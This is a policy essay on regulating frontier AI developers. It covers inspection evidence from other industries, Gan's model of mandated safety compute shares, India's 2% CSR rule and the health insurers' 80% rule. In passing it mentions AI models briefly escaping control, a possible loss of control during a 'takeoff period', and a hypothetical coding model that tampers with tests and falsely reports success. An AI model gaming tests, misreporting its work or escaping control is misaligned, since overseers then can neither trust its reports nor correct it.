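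The state laws add some costs directly. New York and Illinois will divide the cost of running their systems among the large developers. The Illinois audit will probably cost more. If ten auditors spent three months on it, at $1 million a year each, it would cost $2.5 million, which is 0.5% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and a trivial share for the largest developers. The maximum fine for failing to hire an auditor the first time is $1 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip the first audit.

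### How far the evidence from other industries carries over

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, which makes it hard to measure a law's effects but easier to enforce it. OSHA inspects less than 1% of the workplaces it regulates each year, whereas an AI regulator could visit every leading developer several times. In Watson's model, a small fine can work when inspectors are likely to find a fault. Suppose fixing a fault costs a developer $10 million, and inspectors have a 90% chance of finding it and can order the repair. A fine of about $1.1 million would then be enough to make the developer fix the fault in advance.

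If officials could impose a fine but not order the repair, the fine would have to exceed $11 million. The penalty sections of the state laws provide only for fines, which are far smaller. The finding that repeated inspections improve safety should apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on how many companies there are. Johnson's estimate that one press release had the same effect as 210 inspections doesn't apply, because it depends on there being hundreds of similar workplaces nearby.

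Inspectors also have to know what to look for. Cal/OSHA's inspectors could see that a machine had no guard, but nobody has agreed on how to measure the likelihood that an AI model will cause a disaster. Findings about symbolic compliance, such as judges' deference to employers' policies, therefore apply more strongly to AI. The history of scrubbers applies less well, because it depended on a standard that engineers could prove they had met.

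Parts of AI safety are much easier to check. An inspector could find out whether a test computer has an open route to the internet, who can copy an unreleased model, and whether a company ran the tests listed in its framework. An inspection before the test might have found the open route in Anthropic's July evaluations. The evidence from workplace inspections is a reasonable guide for containment and security, but it offers little help in judging whether a model would behave well in situations that nobody has tested.

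Researchers judged the workplace and pollution rules by counting injuries or measuring emissions, but AI disasters are also too rare for counting them to reveal much about whether a law works. Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of 20 years without a disaster would be about 90% with the law and 82% without it, so getting through that period without one would be only weak evidence that the law worked.

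The evidence on medical device lawsuits also comes from frequent injuries, so it offers little guidance on liability for disasters. Near misses could provide better information. Nuclear regulators and operators can learn from emergency shutdowns that hurt nobody, and AI regulators could learn from models that briefly escape control. Regulators will collect little of this information under the state laws if the incidents covered are mainly those that kill or injure people.

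AI also changes faster than most of the products in the earlier studies, so Rogers's results for established medical devices don't justify lighter review of new models. A fixed list of tests is likely to go out of date, and companies can prepare for whatever is on it, as carmakers did for the driver-side crash test. Rules that let companies update their own plans avoid some of this problem. Bennear's study of pollution planning suggests that such rules can reduce harm, but the plants it covered used familiar chemicals and could often find cheaper substitutes.

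The results on deadlines do apply when technology changes quickly. Carmakers invested in cleaner engines under a deadline they believed only Congress could postpone. The EU has already postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Companies that expect further delays have less reason to prepare early.

Because regulators are short of experts, the Boeing 737 MAX is the most relevant warning. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the office, according to Arab 48. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If those facilities have enough skilled staff, officials won't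 have to rely entirely on what developers choose to tell them.

The American states have less of this capacity. California sends incident reports and summaries of internal risks to an office that coordinates responses to earthquakes and wildfires, and Illinois gives a similar agency the main role. Staff at these agencies may be able to tell whether a report is late or incomplete, but would find it much harder to judge the testing behind it.

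## Requiring a fixed share of budget or computing power

An official who can't judge a safety test may still be able to find out how much a company spent on it. The most direct mandate would therefore require AI developers to spend a minimum share of their budget or computing power on safety. Companies couldn't comply just by publishing a framework.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) made the best-known proposal. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, whose 25 authors included some of the most cited researchers in the field, noted that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. It gave no calculation to support the figure of a third and didn't ask for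 a law to enforce it. Anthropic would have had to increase its 6% of research computing power more than fivefold to reach a third.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting rapid AI progress, went further with a proposal called Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as essentially an arms control deal, under which the United States and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that the plan includes minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. The plan also limits which models companies may use for research and sets a monthly ceiling on risk.

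### Who gives up the computing power

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where the extra computing power for safety should come from. In his model, a company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research (making its AI more powerful), 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period" during which people could permanently lose control of AI. The period begins when AI can do the coding in AI research and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts.

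If a company takes computing power for safety research from serving customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it takes the computing power from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each dangerous capability arrives but exposes people to existing models for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra time to learn outweighs the longer exposure, and a unit of computing power moved from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than a unit moved from customers.

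Slowing research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for computing power, because the company no longer needs capability research once the takeoff period ends and can then use those chips to serve customers, if customers have a use for them. Gan compares the two sources by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose.

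| Computing power customers can use afterwards | Danger removed if customers pay | Danger removed if research pays | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the total | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% of the total | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5%, but this depends on the starting shares. If capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, the computing power should come from capability research, however much customers can use later. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. This suggests that Anthropic should slow its capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share for research could be below 64%.

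### How the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%

Gan limits customers' loss to 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff period. Within that limit, a company can raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 14.8% and keep it there, taking all the extra from customers. Customers lose about 22% of their computing power but only 11.5% of its value, because Gan assumes that they give up the least valuable uses first. The larger safety share lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%.

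The fall to 51% requires a safety share that changes over time. The company starts by using more than a third of its computing power for safety and gradually reduces that share to 5% by the time its models are halfway to their final level of capability. Early safety work protects people for the rest of the period, and customers lose less from it because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. A law that fixed a single percentage would achieve only about three-quarters of the improvement.

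When the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases the chance of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

where H is the danger added up over the takeoff period. The policy roughly halves H, from 1.39 to 0.71 in one case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the other.

Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating it from data. The same example includes a judgment that a stricter safety regime would lower the risk to 40%. Gan interprets that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the risk that much. The model therefore assumes that a year of safety research greatly reduces the risk.

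It also has to assume how much more a company learns by adding computing power. Gan uses

learning = 0.5 + 0.5·√(s/5)

where s is the percentage of computing power in safety and learning is 1 at the starting share of 5%. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power at all, because the company picks it up by studying models already in use. Raising s from 5 to 14.8 increases the rate of learning by about 36%. If all safety research were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes and the starting risk were still 75%, his formulas imply that the 14.8% share would lower the risk only to about 73%.

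The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because AI systems still under human control can help make their successors safe. If the danger continues after that, a fixed share that stays within the same limit on lost service leaves the chance of catastrophe at about 99%. The baseline further assumes that safety knowledge stays useful as models get stronger, that regulators can see what every chip is doing, and that the one company in the model does not want to evade the rule. Gan calls the numbers conditional on these judgments. They are a good reason to consider when a quota should apply and who pays for it, but weak evidence that a quota would reduce risk by a particular amount.

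As an alternative, the think tank IFP proposes government incentives that would start only if automated AI research passed a threshold for serious risk. Companies would then be encouraged to move computing power and staff from that research to serving customers or to safety work. This would avoid imposing a quota on companies whose models posed little risk. But it wouldn't build up safety knowledge before the threshold was reached, when doing so costs least in Gan's model.

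### India's 2% rule

No country has required AI companies to spend a fixed share of their budget or computing power on safety, but India has made companies spend a fixed share of profit on social causes. Since the 2015 fiscal year, companies above certain thresholds for profit, sales or net worth have had to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on causes such as education, health and the environment, or explain why they didn't. Companies that did neither could be fined 10,000 rupees, then worth about $150, plus 1,000 rupees a day.

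*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) studied the rule's effect on the 55 of India's 100 largest companies that had complete figures for the years just before and after it began.

| Spending before the rule | Companies | Average share of profit before | Average share after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
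| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

The low spenders added 8.5 billion rupees and the high spenders cut 3.4 billion, which offset 40% of the increase. Total spending still rose by about 16%.

The sample is small, and every company in it faced the rule, so there was no comparison group. Even without the rule, unusually high spenders might have cut back and unusually low spenders might have spent more. But Dharmapala and Khanna found that companies already spending between 1% and 2%, which was around or above the sample's average, also increased their spending. After the rule began, many companies spent exactly 2%, which is hard to explain by chance.

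The high spenders may have been giving partly to stand out, and the law made giving less distinctive. They may also have started to see 2% as the proper amount. *Why comply with an unenforced policy?* (2020) argues that the law created a social norm of spending 2%, which companies followed without enforcement because of social pressure and concern for their reputations. The same norm could raise spending at some companies and lower it at others. Tantri (2023), in *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*, also argues that the mandate discouraged voluntary giving over a five-year period around the law.

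Smaller companies had less voluntary spending to lose, and most had reported none. In a broader sample of nearly 4,000 companies, Dharmapala and Khanna found that the law made companies about 33 percentage points more likely to spend anything on social causes. They assumed that companies that reported no such spending had none, so some of the increase could be due to better reporting.

A quota for AI could have worse results, because so few companies build the most capable models. Suppose two companies of equal size use 4% and 20% of their computing power for safety, and a new law requires 10%. If they reacted in the same proportions as the Indian companies, the first would rise to about 7.5% and the second would fall to about 13%. The total computing power they use for safety would fall by about 15%. The law could forbid companies above the minimum to make cuts, but that would give companies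 a reason not to exceed the minimum.

### The 80% rule for health insurers

American health insurers face a quota that officials do enforce. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required them to spend on medical claims at least 80% of the premiums they collect from individuals and small employers, and at least 85% of those from large employers. An insurer that collects $100 from individual customers and pays $79 in claims has to refund $1. Congress wanted insurers to keep less for administration and profit, and expected premiums to fall.

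If an insurer must spend at least 80% of its premiums on claims, and it collects $100 but pays out $74, it can comply by cutting premiums to $92.50 or by letting claims rise to $80. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had historically fallen below the minimum with insurers that already met it. Premiums hardly changed, but claims at the low-spending insurers rose by 7% in the individual market, almost exactly enough to close the gap. In the group market, claims rose by an estimated 2%, though that figure is imprecise.

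The rule removed the reward for keeping costs down. If an insurer with $80 in claims negotiates a hospital's prices down by $1, it has to pay for the negotiation and then pass the saving on to its customers, so it is easier to let the hospital charge more.

Cicala and colleagues considered whether insurers had simply relabelled administrative costs as medical claims. Administrative spending seemed to fall slightly, but far too little to explain the rise in claims. The study's main weakness is that it shows only how the two groups of insurers changed relative to each other. It would miss any effect of the rule on insurers that already complied, and other parts of the health law took effect at about the same time.

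Higher claims may have partly benefited patients. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably gone to lowering what patients paid out of pocket. If the rest went to higher hospital prices for the same treatment, patients gained nothing from that part. Claims data can't show how much went to each.

An AI safety quota would create the same problem, because it would reward companies for using computing power whether or not they needed it. Suppose a company must use 15 units of computing power on safety and finds a way to run the same tests with nine. Ideally, it would use the other six for new safety research, but it could also repeat the old tests until it had used all 15. An auditor who counted only computing power would see no difference. Engineers would also have less reason to look for more efficient methods.

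A budget quota would let companies comply by paying more for the same work. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so if every developer had to double its safety budget within a year, developers could spend much of the money outbidding each other for the same people. Higher pay would eventually attract more researchers, but training them takes years.

### Training that makes a model safer and more useful

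Safety work on an AI model is often harder to recognise than a medical claim, because the same training can reduce danger and improve the product. Suppose a company's coding model sometimes reports that its program works when it has only tampered with the test. The company uses 10 units of computing power to train the model to report its failures. People can supervise an honest model more easily, and Bengio and colleagues list oversight and honesty among the problems their proposed one-third share should pay for. Customers would also pay more for a model whose reports they could believe.

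The company has 100 units for research and development and uses four of them for work that everyone agrees is safety research. The law requires 10. Whether the company complies depends on whether the auditor counts the honesty training as safety research.

| Auditor's rule | Honesty training that counts | Safety share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count work whose stated purpose is safety | 10 units | 14% | Passes |
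| Count half of any work with two purposes | 5 units | 9% | Fails |
| Leave out work the company would do anyway | None | 4% | Fails |

A project's stated purpose is the easiest criterion to check, but also the easiest to fake. Once the quota is in force, an engineer who wants a training run approved will write "safety" on the request, and the company will relabel every similar project. The company could then meet the quota without changing anything it does. Counting only half of each such project is harder to exploit, but the fraction is arbitrary, and a company one unit short of the quota could still relabel two units of other work.

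Counting only safety work that the company would not otherwise do comes closest to measuring additional investment. India's rule similarly excludes spending in the normal course of business. Even so, Dharmapala and Khanna found that affected companies became less likely to advertise, possibly because some replaced advertising with charitable projects that also promoted them. An auditor of an AI company would have to decide, for example, whether the company would have trained its model to be honest anyway for commercial reasons. Managers would know better than the auditor, but they would have an incentive to say no so that the training counted toward the requirement.

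The auditor could instead measure the training's effects. The company would train a second copy of the model without the honesty examples and compare the two. If the examples reduced false claims of success from 8% to 2% and raised the share of tasks completed from 60% to 66%, the training clearly improved both honesty and productivity. But the auditor couldn't tell from those figures whether six points of honesty are worth more than six points of productivity. The comparison would also use more computing power, which the company would want to count as safety work.

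Gan cites research finding that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but separating safety research from capability research is harder. Companies would also have to start keeping records of how they use their computing power. Anthropic told investors that it plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6% estimate relied on staff labelling a week's work as best they could. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for independent auditors but sets no share for them to check.

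The classification matters even if companies are honest. Gan tested fixed shares under 13 sets of assumptions about safety research. Uncertainty about how productive the research would be hardly affected which share was best, but uncertainty about whether it would also make models more capable did much more harm. In the worst case, it raised the chance of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points compared with the best share he tested. A regulator would therefore gain more from learning to recognise dual-purpose work than from predicting how quickly safety research will progress.

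A legislature could count only work with little commercial value toward the required share, such as studying how a model might deceive its evaluators. That would make it harder to relabel product work as safety research, but it would also push companies away from training that fixes problems in the models customers use. The AI Futures Project's condition that safety research be transparent would also help, because outside researchers could see the work and object if a company had passed off a product improvement as safety. But companies would need an exception for research that would help attackers if published, and an auditor would have to judge that work without help from outside researchers.
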